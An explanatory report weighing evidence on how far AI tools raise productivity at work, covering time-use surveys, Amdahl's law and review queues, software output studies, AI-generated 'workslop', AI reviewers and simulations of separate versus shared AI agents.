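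Some people may now gain far more than any of these trials found. Epoch AI, a research group, used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes to OpenAI's public Codex repository. By these estimates, in a small but growing fraction of cases, one contributor's output for a day would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. But Codex is OpenAI's own coding agent, so the people who work on it are not typical users.

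Much of that extra work might also not have been worth doing by hand. To separate speed from value, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made the work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but have little need for it.

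Even the lower figure may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Workers at a company studied in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) also used AI for work they would otherwise have put off. Technical staff with coding agents reported saving a median of nine hours. But when asked what kind of value the week's tasks had created, 59% named experiments and learning that had "not yet brought tangible value". The nine hours also exclude the time people spent on colleagues' AI-generated material.

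### Hours saved in a week

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming produce the longest-running estimate for the workforce as a whole. Every quarter they ask a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 whether they used generative AI for their job in the past week. Those who used it estimate how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* puts the saving at 2.17% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.41% in late 2024, counting everyone who didn't use AI as saving nothing.

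The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives two more numbers from the same survey. In that quarter 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, and 6.3% of all work hours involved it. For a company of 100 people who each work 40 hours a week, the figures translate as follows:

- The company works 4,000 hours a week, and 252 of them (6.3%) involve AI.
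- AI saves 87 hours (2.17%). Without it, the work done in those 252 hours would have taken 339.
- The time for AI-assisted work therefore falls by 87/339, or 26%.
- Shared among the 39 people who use AI, the saving is about 2.2 hours each, or 5.5% of their week.
- Shared among all 100 employees, it is 52 minutes each.

A cut of 26% is as large as many of the gains measured in trials, but it shrinks to 2% because people use AI for only a small part of their work. Likewise, the sales analyst who now finishes the monthly report by lunch saves only four hours in a month of about 168, or 2.4%. Even if AI wrote the report instantly, the analyst would save at most the 4.8% of the month that the report used to take.

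The time AI saves each user has barely changed. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) had already put it at 5.4% of working hours, so most of the growth in total time saved since then seems to come from more people using AI. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) gives a lower figure, 3.8%. It also reports that about half of users save almost no time, while a small group saves more than 20%.

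A survey of 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026 found the same imbalance. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) report that 9% of workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and that this group accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Bick and colleagues may miss some of this imbalance because the highest answer in their survey is "more than 4" hours, which groups people who saved five hours with people who saved fifteen. All of these figures are also self-reported, so there is the same risk that people count easier work as quicker work.

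### How far to trust the 83%

Miro's figure cannot describe workers in general, because many don't use AI and can hardly say that it made them more productive. Kemp's Gallup report, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, found that only 52% of US employees used AI in their jobs at all in the second quarter of 2026. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* found that in May, 65% of employees whose organizations had introduced AI saw a positive effect on their own productivity and efficiency. Only 17% said the effect was extremely positive.

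The 83% figure is believable for people who use AI regularly. Kemp reports that the share who see a gain rises from 45% of those who use AI for one or two purposes to 90% of those who use it for seven or more, though this may be because people who find AI useful look for more uses. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports an even closer figure from its March survey, in which 86% of workers who had used AI in the past week said it had saved them some time. That 86% includes the 25% who had saved less than an hour and the 31% who had saved one or two hours, while only 15% had saved more than four.

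Most of the 83% of Miro's respondents who said AI helps them are probably right, since the trials found gains in writing, support and much of programming, and METR's later data lean toward a gain too. The most likely exceptions are experts working on material they know well. The surveys suggest that a typical AI user saves an hour or two a week, which may be too high if people mistake less effort for less time. A respondent who runs coding agents all day could be saving much more. Miro did not publish how many of its respondents work that way, so the 83% figure is consistent with a gain of 2% or 20%.

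## Why a faster task may not speed up the whole process

A worker who saves 20% of the week may add little to what the company produces, because one person's task is usually a single step in a longer process. The other steps take as long as before, and some take longer if the faster worker sends them more work. In software, where each stage leaves records, large gains in writing code have led to much smaller gains in finished products.

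### How the other steps limit the gain

Suppose a company takes ten working days to get a sales proposal to a customer. An employee drafts it in three days, and pricing, legal checks and approval take the other seven. If AI halves the drafting time, the customer gets the proposal in 8.5 days, so the whole process is only about 1.18 times as fast (10/8.5), even though drafting is twice as fast.

The general rule is Amdahl's law, which takes its name from Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who made the argument in 1967 about machines with several processors. If AI speeds up a share p of a process by a factor s, the whole process speeds up by

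1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

In the example, p is 0.3 and s is 2. A better AI tool raises s, but the speed-up of the whole process cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). Even if AI drafted the proposal instantly, the other steps would still take seven days, and the process would be only 1.43 times as fast.

AutoIND, a tool that drafts applications to test new drugs in people, cut the time for a first draft by about 97%, according to *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025). Experts still had to clarify the text, correct its terminology and make sure it was complete. If drafting took 30% of the application's total time, a 97% cut would make the whole process 1.41 times as fast. Eliminating drafting time entirely would raise that only to 1.43, so the company would gain much more from shortening the experts' work than from a faster drafting tool.

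The value of p depends on whether the company wants to reduce labor or delivery time. Drafting the sales proposal takes 30% of the ten days, but it might take 80% of the paid hours, because the proposal spends most of the other seven days waiting in someone's inbox. Halving the drafting time would then cut labor by 40%, but the customer would get the proposal only 15% sooner.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If the lawyers start their checks on the first day and need five days, the customer waits five days for these two steps whether an employee finishes the draft in one day or three.

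### How a queue forms

The formula treats the time for every other step as fixed. That is often wrong when AI makes people more productive, because they send more work to the next step. That step can become the bottleneck, meaning its capacity limits the output of the whole process.

Suppose a reviewer can clear ten items a day. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time an item spends waiting and under review, in days, is

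1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If seven items arrive each day, each spends an average of a third of a day waiting and being reviewed. If nine arrive, the average is a full day, so a 29% rise in arrivals triples the time. At 9.5 items a day the average is two days, and at 9.9 it is ten. The review itself takes only a tenth of a day on average, and the rest is waiting.

Items arrive in bunches, so some have to wait even though the reviewer can handle more items than arrive overall. A reviewer who has nothing to do on Monday morning can't save that time for Monday afternoon, when four items arrive at once.

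This can cancel out the time that AI saves. If each item took a day to write before AI and half a day afterwards, the total time from start to approval would rise from 1.33 days to 1.5. The writers would still be right that they work twice as fast, and the company would finish nine items a day instead of seven.

The model assumes one reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that nobody gives up waiting and that conditions stay the same long enough for the average to settle. Most of these assumptions don't hold in real offices. If nine items a day arrived at even intervals and each took a tenth of a day to review, none would wait. Waits would also be shorter if several reviewers shared one queue, even if each were as busy as the single reviewer. But as long as arrivals and review times are irregular, waiting times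 rise steeply when reviewers get close to full capacity.

At ten or more arrivals a day, the formula no longer applies because there is no stable average. With 12 arrivals a day, the reviewer falls two items behind every day. After 20 working days, 40 items are waiting, and a new one waits four days for its turn. Eventually the company has to add reviewers, slow down the authors, review more quickly or let some items through unreviewed.

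### A company that doubled its output

A mid-sized software company ran into this problem after its chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the shared version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

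To find out how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that person started using AI tools. They subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. If the new target led everyone to submit 10% more in a given month, for example, this subtraction would remove that 10% from the estimate of AI's effect.

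Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. The main estimate is that by April 2026 AI had raised each developer's output by 46%. The size of this gain is uncertain because nobody assigned the tools at random. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither result was clearly distinguishable from chance. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

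The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the share of changes that the company later undid did not rise.

But the number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of changes, so the load on each reviewer doubled. In the queue example, that would bring 14 items a day to someone who can clear ten. The company's reviewers coped by commenting on a smaller share of the changes, and the company handed much of the reviewing to AI. For every 100 pull requests it handled in early 2025, the figures work out roughly as follows:

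| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Received a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but they approved most of the additional ones without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

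Careful human review also became slower. Before the surge, 90% of the changes that received a written comment were finished within about 63 hours. That 90% threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all changes, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more and more changes bypassed the slow review queue.

It is hard to say whether the company lost anything by this. If human reviewers had mostly been approving sound code, skipping them removed a delay that served little purpose, and the steady share of reverted changes fits that view. But a company usually reverts a change only when somebody notices a serious problem soon afterwards. He and colleagues note that their measures don't cover defects, outages or code that will be hard to maintain, so problems caused by lighter review could still appear later.

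The company was also an unusually favorable place for AI. It did not limit spending on AI tools, and the gain was concentrated in newer code. Developers' output rose by 44% in newer code repositories and by 12% in those from before 2022, though the 12% rise could be due to chance. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The AI cost of each pull request therefore rose more than tenfold.

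### From code to software that people use

He and colleagues had no records of the company's releases, so they could not tell whether twice as many code changes gave customers more or better software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the study that MIT Sloan summarized. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and combined the public record of their work with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools.

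The researchers matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been about equally active on the same date a year earlier. Apparent non-users from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many could have been using AI privately. They then compared how far each developer's output had moved from its earlier average.

A weakness of this method is that people may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period. To see how much that mattered, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on activity. After people adopted Docker, which packages a program so it runs on any machine, activity showed a lasting rise of 23%, some of which may be a real benefit of the tool. The effects of AI agents on coding were much larger, so busy periods can't explain most of them.

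The gain shrank at each stage between writing code and releasing software:

| Measure of output | Level with AI, as a multiple of the level without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, which the researchers measured in commits, therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%.

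The 180% is the sum of three estimates. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, added 36%. Agents that work alongside the developer added 109%, and agents that work on their own added 34%. The first estimate comes from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and the other two from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group raised its output by 180%.

The figures also average each person's percentage change, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain, while a professional who goes from 100 to 110 counts as 10%. Among the most active quarter of developers, agents that work alongside them raised commits by 62%, compared with 109% across all developers. A company that employs full-time programmers can probably expect a gain closer to 62%.

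The table may exaggerate how much of the gain disappears. AI agents tend to write longer code than people, which inflates the number of lines. The number of releases may understate progress, because a team that releases monthly will still have twelve releases a year even if each contains twice as many improvements. The gain in finished software could therefore be larger than 30%, though it would have to be much larger to match the gain in coding.

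Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further work, such as checking the code and fitting it together. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. A value of zero would mean that extra code is worthless without extra work at the next stage, while a value well above one would mean that plentiful code could largely make up for a shortage of that work. By their estimates, an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59%.

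That limit applies when the amount of work at the later stages stays fixed. A company could do better by moving people from writing to reviewing, or by using AI for the later stages too. The researchers fitted their model to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, and found that agents exceeded its predictions for files, commits and pull requests. They think this is because agents also help with those stages, so the gap between code and releases may narrow as AI takes on more of the process.

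A software release is worth little to a company if nobody uses it. By April 2026, about 100,000 new apps a month were appearing in Apple's App Store, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 before 2025. New apps on Google Play recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000, and new Chrome extensions more than doubled. Yet the total use of each month's new products in their first three months did not rise. Demirer and colleagues measured use by downloads for Google Play and Chrome, and by the number of ratings for Apple, which does not publish downloads.

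More of the new products also found almost no audience. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The apps may have been poor, or people may not have had time to look through so many, and the data can't separate these explanations. This part of the study compares trends before and after agents became common, without a comparison group. It also leaves out software that companies build for their own staff or sell directly to other businesses, which doesn't need to get noticed in an app store.

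### Poor AI output in office work

Office processes rarely leave such detailed records, so the evidence that AI creates extra work there comes mainly from surveys. In one survey, a finance worker described receiving something a colleague had made with AI. The worker could rewrite it, make the colleague rewrite it or "just call it good enough". A retail director checked the information, held meetings with other supervisors about it and then redid the work anyway.

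Both accounts come from *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, a 2025 Harvard Business Review article by Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues. The researchers work at Stanford University and at BetterUp, a company that sells coaching. They call such material workslop, meaning AI slop that looks like good work, and argue that it moves effort from the sender to the recipient.

In a survey of 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States in August and September 2025, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Most of it came from colleagues at the same level, but 18% went from employees to their managers and 16% came from managers or other senior staff. Recipients said each case took an average of one hour and 56 minutes to deal with.

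BetterUp gives a slightly lower average of 1 hour and 51 minutes, which it says is about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work properly. Suppose a document would take the sender 91 minutes without AI but takes 10 with it. The sender saves 81 minutes and the recipient loses 111, so the company loses 30 minutes overall. The sender could truthfully report a productivity gain in Miro's survey, and the recipient might be among the 59% who said they had more AI output to review.

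However, the 20 minutes is only the recipient's guess about the sender's work. The sender's time may also be worth more or less than the recipient's. If a junior employee saves an hour by sending a weak draft to a senior manager, the company can lose money even if the manager fixes it in half an hour.

#### The $9 million estimate

Niederhoffer and colleagues used respondents' salaries and time estimates to put the cost of workslop at $186 a month, and at more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The total follows only if the $186 applies to people who receive workslop, whom this calculation puts at 41% of the workforce:

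10,000 × 0.41 × $186 × 12 = $9.15 million

Averaged over all employees, the cost is about $76 a month each. BetterUp and The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* both give the $186 as a cost per employee, but that would make the total $22 million.

The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the survey's other answers. For someone who earns $40 an hour, $186 pays for about 4.7 hours, or between two and three cases of workslop a month. But people who had encountered workslop said it made up 15.4% of the content they received at work. At that rate, they would receive only about 16 items a month, and most desk workers receive far more. Respondents may have thought of their worst cases when estimating the time, and may ignore or quickly fix most of the rest.

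A larger problem is that the survey has no figure for how long people spent fixing colleagues' bad documents before they had AI, so nobody knows how much of this work is new. The article says, "There has always been sloppy work". Recipients also have to guess whether a colleague used AI. The $9 million estimate is therefore closer to the cost of bad documents that recipients blame on AI than to the cost AI has added for a company.

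Even taken at face value, $9.15 million is a modest sum for a company of that size. If the average salary were $80,000, it would be 1.1% of the wage bill. Bick and colleagues estimate that AI saves 2.17% of working hours, about twice that share. The cost can't be subtracted directly from the saving, because the two surveys cover different people and both rely on self-reports. But together they suggest that fixing poor AI output could use up a substantial part of the time AI saves, though probably not all of it.

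#### Later surveys

BetterUp and Stanford continued the research until March 2026 and surveyed nearly 2,300 workers and leaders in the United States, Canada and Britain. BetterUp reports that 44% of Canadian desk workers had received workslop in the past month and 55% admitted sending it. The admissions are valuable because senders know whether they used AI. The 44% figure is not evidence that the problem has grown since the first survey, because that survey covered only Americans.

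BetterUp has a commercial interest in how the problem is explained. Its infographic about the findings describes its coaching platform as the remedy, just above the note on the survey's method. *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) blames management for the problem, not the technology. That may well be true, since workers under pressure to use AI have a reason to send whatever it produces, but it is also the most helpful explanation for a company that trains managers.

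Poor AI output may also be harder to spot than poor human work. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that scientific reviewers used to treat a clear, polished paper as a sign of months of effort. AI can now produce polished text on demand, so reviewers can no longer use the writing to tell good work from bad. A manager who once rejected a careless report after one page may now have to read all of it.

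If so, AI can lengthen a queue both by increasing the number of items to review and by making each one take longer to judge. In the earlier example, a reviewer who can clear ten items a day and receives nine has an average turnaround of one day. If more careful reading cuts the reviewer's capacity to 9.5 items a day, the average turnaround doubles to two days, even if the reviewer still receives nine.

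### Whether AI can do the reviewing

The obvious remedy is to have AI review the work too. If an AI check removed the simple errors first, the reviewer might clear 15 items a day instead of ten. With nine items arriving each day, each would then take an average of a sixth of a day to get through review, half the time it took before AI, when only seven arrived. The software company that He and colleagues studied used AI review and kept up with its output, so review need not remain a bottleneck.

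How much human review a company can give up depends on what AI misses. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* family journals. The AI reviewers were good at finding additional problems, and 81.8% of the points that only they raised were correct.

AI reviewers were less good at replacing a whole group of people. Three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that the human reviewers had picked out, but made only 46.3% of the humans' specific criticisms. Two AI reviewers also made the same criticism of the same part 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans. A second AI reviewer is therefore likely to add less than a second person would, and a company that replaces three human checks with three AI checks may get much less than three independent opinions.

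*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a similar impression among people who received AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. In the organizers' survey, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. But 49.4% thought the AI had missed points that a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said the AI had changed their assessment of a paper.

Scientific papers are harder to judge than most office documents, and a sales report probably does not need three expert reviewers. AI reviewers are also improving, and Kostakos expects AI eventually to write and review most papers because people cannot read fast enough. AI can probably already remove the bottleneck for simple, routine checks, such as whether the figures in a report match the accounts. It helps less when the reviewer has to know something that is not in the document, such as what a customer was promised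 on the phone.

### Whether decisions are the final bottleneck

Miro sees decision-making as the bottleneck. When it announced it was buying Reforge, which makes AI tools for product teams, Miro said the problem is often "deciding what to build", not how to code faster. Forrester finds this reasoning sound. Even if AI can produce ideas, designs and code at almost no cost, people still have to agree on which to pursue and who will answer for the result.

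Amdahl's law supports part of this argument. Suppose approval takes two of the ten days the sales proposal needs. Halving the approval time would make the original process 1.11 times as fast. Once AI has removed the three days of drafting, the process takes seven days, and the same improvement makes it 1.17 times as fast. Speeding up decisions therefore matters more as the other steps get faster, even if decisions take no longer than they did before.

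But the software studies do not show that decisions about what to build are the bottleneck. At the company where output doubled, work piled up in code review. Reviewers decide whether the code is sound, and a colleague who knows the code can do this without consulting the rest of the company. Neither study recorded how long teams took to choose their next project.

Evidence from the app stores supports Miro's argument somewhat better. Developers published many more apps without attracting more use. That would happen if they could build quickly but chose the wrong things to build, but it would also happen if the apps were good and customers had no time to try them. Customers' attention would then be the bottleneck, and better decisions inside the company would help only if they led to products that people noticed.

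The shared workspace that Miro proposes could even slow decisions down if ten people who can now see a draft all expect to comment before anyone approves it.

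## Information scattered across tools and teams

Scattered information probably uses up some of the time AI saves, but nobody has shown that it is the main reason individual gains fail to reach the whole company. In experiments, AI changes work people control alone sooner than work they have to coordinate with others, as Miro would expect. But people with a private AI tool also did some of what colleagues used to contribute, which doesn't fit Miro's explanation well.

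### How separate tools lead to conflicting work

Suppose a company is about to launch a coffee machine. A marketer, a salesperson and a support manager each ask a separate AI tool to draft a document. The marketer uploads the campaign plan, the salesperson uploads last month's product sheet, and the support manager uploads the engineers' notes. Only the notes are up to date. The launch has moved from 1 March to 15 March, and the machine no longer has a milk frother. The press release therefore gives the wrong date, the brochure advertises the frother, and the support guide contradicts both. All three read well, so nobody notices the conflicts until a colleague compares the documents.

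Pete Bradd of Miro told Gupta that this way of working leads to "more time spent reconciling work between team members than AI ever saved". Whether that is true depends on how long the reconciling took before AI:

| | Before AI | With AI | With AI, if reconciling takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the three drafts | 12 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Reconciling them | 6 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
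| Total | 18 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours |

The three employees had different information before they used AI, so drafts they wrote by hand would also have contradicted one another. If reconciling the drafts takes six hours either way, scattered information slows the launch, but the company still keeps all six hours that AI saves. It loses them only if AI makes the reconciling take longer.

Miro's explanation combines three claims about how that could happen:

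- **Information is hard to reach.** The marketer's AI tool cannot open the engineers' notes, so it uses the old date.
- **People duplicate work.** The marketer and the salesperson each have AI write a product description because neither knows that the other has one.
- **People talk to each other less.** The marketer would once have phoned an engineer to ask how the machine works, and would have heard about the new date in passing. Now the marketer asks the AI instead.

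These problems have different remedies. An AI tool that can search all the company's documents could find the right date without a shared workspace. A shared workspace would make the second product description easier to spot, but it would not recover what was said on the phone call. In TechRadar's *AI is working, but only for the individual*, a product lead at Miro argues that shared AI would also reduce switching between platforms and make output more consistent, but gives no measurements of either benefit.

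### Email and meetings

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest trial in real offices, which ran at 66 firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the 7,137 workers were randomly chosen to receive Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs. Microsoft sells Copilot and ran the trial, but the researchers took their results from software records, not from workers' impressions.

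For workers who used Copilot in at least half the weeks, they estimate these changes:

| Activity | Average before Copilot | Change with regular use |
|---|---|---|
| Email, per week | 11.7 hours | 3.6 hours less |
| Video meetings, per week | 5.2 hours | No clear change |
| Time to finish a document written alone | 158 hours | No clear change |
| Time to finish a document written with colleagues | 288 hours | 73 hours less |

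The document times run from creation to completion, including nights and weekends. The email saving averaged 1.3 hours a week across everyone offered Copilot. The 3.6-hour estimate assigns that whole saving to regular users, so it is too high if occasional users also saved time.

Workers replied to about as many email conversations as before, in less time. Their meeting time did not fall, even though they used Copilot more in meetings than anywhere else, often for summaries. Dillon and colleagues think the most likely reason for the difference is that people can change how they handle their own inbox, but shortening a meeting requires other people's agreement. Workers with Copilot were very slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which they could do without changing the meeting for anyone else.

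Alternatively, meetings may have become more useful, and people may have moved more work into them. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), gives brainstorming as an example. If so, steady meeting hours would hide a real benefit. Dillon and colleagues found little change in the kinds of meetings people attended, which favors the explanation about coordination, but they could not see what people did in the meetings.

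The result supports Miro's view that AI changes individual habits first, but it gives less support to the idea that fragmented tools are to blame. Copilot could search any company email, chat or document that the worker had permission to open, yet meetings stayed the same length. The workers probably lacked an agreement with colleagues to work differently.

Documents with several authors were finished about three days sooner, while those with one author took as long as before, so the gains were not limited to solo work. Dillon and colleagues suggest that Copilot may help people keep up with their co-authors' edits. Meeting time and the number of email replies held steady, so there was no sign that people talked to each other less, although the records don't include phone calls or corridor chats.

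### One person with AI or two people without

The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble usually develops early product ideas in small teams of technical and commercial staff. Its executives told researchers that they struggled to find time for both sides to meet. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could do part of the job of a missing technical or commercial colleague.

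They randomly assigned employees to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Everyone spent a day on a real problem from their own part of the business, and experts scored the solutions without knowing who had used AI. The published version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* covers 791 people and gives these gains over a person working alone without AI:

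| Who did the work | Gain in quality |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | About 6% |
| One person with AI | About 10% |
| Two people with AI | About 10% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two without it, so the company could have had two solutions of that quality instead of one for the same staff time.

The experiment is also directly relevant to silos between departments. Without AI, technical staff working alone proposed mostly technical solutions and commercial staff mostly commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. Miro blames private AI sessions for keeping gains from spreading, yet these people were working with AI in private sessions, and it helped them think beyond their own specialism.

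But AI can replace a colleague's general expertise more easily than the facts that only the colleague knows. An engineer can use a language model to work out how a marketer might sell a coffee machine, but can't learn from it that the marketing team booked advertisements for 1 March unless somebody has entered that information. The Procter & Gamble task took one day and the partners mostly did not know each other, so the experiment probably offers little evidence about the facts that colleagues build up over months on a project.

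People still benefited from working together. About 15% of pairs with AI produced a solution in the top tenth, compared with about 8% of individuals with AI, though chance could explain the difference. Each person or pair wrote five ideas, and pairs without AI were the best at choosing among their own. About half of them picked their best idea, compared with roughly 37% of those with AI.

This gives some support to Miro's concern about decisions, since AI helped people produce better ideas but not choose between them. But pairs with AI chose no better than individuals with AI, so working together did not solve the problem. Both groups still ended up with better ideas than people without AI because they had better ones to choose from.

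### An AI partner in place of a colleague

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) gave people 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank, either with another person or with an AI agent that could chat, edit the text and choose images. In an earlier account of the experiment, people with an AI partner produced 73% more ad copy per worker than those with a human partner. In the October 2026 revision, which covers 2,234 people and leaves out human pairs in which one partner dropped out, they produced 50% more ads per worker.

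By the revised figures, each person with an AI partner made about 5.8 ads, and each person in a human pair made about 3.8. A human pair therefore made about 7.6 ads together, more than one person with AI, but two people with an AI partner each would have made about 11.6.

Some of that gain may have come from not having to agree with another person. Nobody in the experiment worked entirely alone, so two people working separately without AI might also have made more ads than a pair. Ju and Aral acknowledge that they can't separate AI's contribution from the effect of having to coordinate.

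People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages, and more of them were about the task. Human pairs spent a larger share of their messages on social and emotional matters, such as apologizing for a delay. In human pairs, people who sent more of these messages also produced more ads, but in teams with AI they did not. Perhaps friendly conversation helps people coordinate, in which case a company loses some of that coordination when employees turn to AI instead of each other. But Ju and Aral didn't assign anyone to be friendlier, and pairs who worked well together may have had more to chat about.

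The researchers ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared some 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well, though those made with AI had better text and those made by human pairs had better images.

The ads made with AI also had more similar wording. This makes duplicated work less useful, because a second attempt helps most when it differs from the first. If the marketer and the salesperson both ask AI to describe the coffee machine, the company may pay for two nearly identical texts. The similarity also suggests that conflicts between their drafts would come mainly from the different background information they supplied, not from using separate tools.

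### One agent for each person or one for everyone

AI agents now do some of the coordinating themselves. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated groups in which each person has a separate agent. It tested up to five models in four settings where users shared something limited: a computing budget, a queue for releasing code, a clinic's calendar, and a group order or booking. In every setting, the group did worse when each user had an agent than when one agent served everyone.

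The clinic is the closest to Miro's claim because the researchers varied how scattered the information was. Urgent patients contacted a clinic with no free appointments, and an agent had to fit each one in by a deadline and rebook whoever lost a place. In one version, a single call supplied all the facts about a patient's urgency. In the other, the facts arrived over two to five calls, which could go to different agents if each caller had one. The separate agents could send each other messages and read shared patient notes. The table gives the share of urgent patients for whom everything worked out:

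| Model | Separate agents, facts in one call | Separate agents, facts scattered | One shared agent, facts in one call | One shared agent, facts scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71% | 70% | 83% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% | 45% | 89% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93% | 57% | 97% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 90% | 45% | 90% | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 83% | 68% | 92% | 76% |

For three of the five models, scattering the facts reduced performance much more for separate agents than for a shared one. With GPT-5.6-sol, performance fell by 36 percentage points for the separate agents and by four for the shared agent. Qwen3.8-max's performance fell by about the same amount in both cases, and Claude Opus 5's barely fell.

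The agents did not always use the information available to them. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 failed to help a patient whose facts were scattered, one agent had all the facts by the end. This is like the support manager in the coffee machine example reading the press release, knowing the date was wrong and not correcting it.

Better instructions helped more than a shared agent. Paliskara and colleagues told the separate agents to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information from other callers and to finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate with Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3% across both versions of the clinic. The shared agent, without those instructions, reached 84.3%.

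In the group orders and bookings, agents often committed before reading an important message. One user made a special request, such as paying more so that others could pay less. In 94% to 99% of completed runs, the request had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but it had entered that agent's working context in only 47% to 67%. The researchers reran failed cases with Opus 5, blocking the order until the agent had read its messages. With this change, 73% of the cases succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without it.

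These results are only suggestive for offices, because no human workers took part and the users were competing for something scarce, whereas colleagues on a product launch usually want the same outcome. An employee who spots a contradiction can also ask a colleague about it. A shared agent also changes two things at once, by combining the information and putting a single decision-maker in charge. Part of the problem was that nobody was in charge, since adding a lead agent improved results at every team size in the simulations with a shared computing budget.

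### Whether social skill makes a team smart

Bradd repeated to Laguilles a claim that a team's intelligence is more closely related to social perceptiveness and equal turn-taking than to its members' individual intelligence. Bradd's worry about weaker connections between colleagues depends partly on this claim.

The claim goes back to *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010). The researchers put 699 people in groups of two to five and gave them tasks such as solving visual puzzles, thinking of uses for a brick and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and the researchers called this general ability collective intelligence.

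It had a correlation of 0.26 with members' average social sensitivity, which the researchers measured by asking people to judge emotions from photographs of eyes. The correlation with members' average intelligence was 0.15. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the differences between groups associated with that trait, about 7% for social sensitivity and 2% for intelligence. Bradd puts the two traits in the right order, but both relationships were weak.

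*Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2017) reports a very different result. In its three studies with 312 people, members' individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group IQ. The studies found no support for the idea that turn-taking or empathy made groups smarter.

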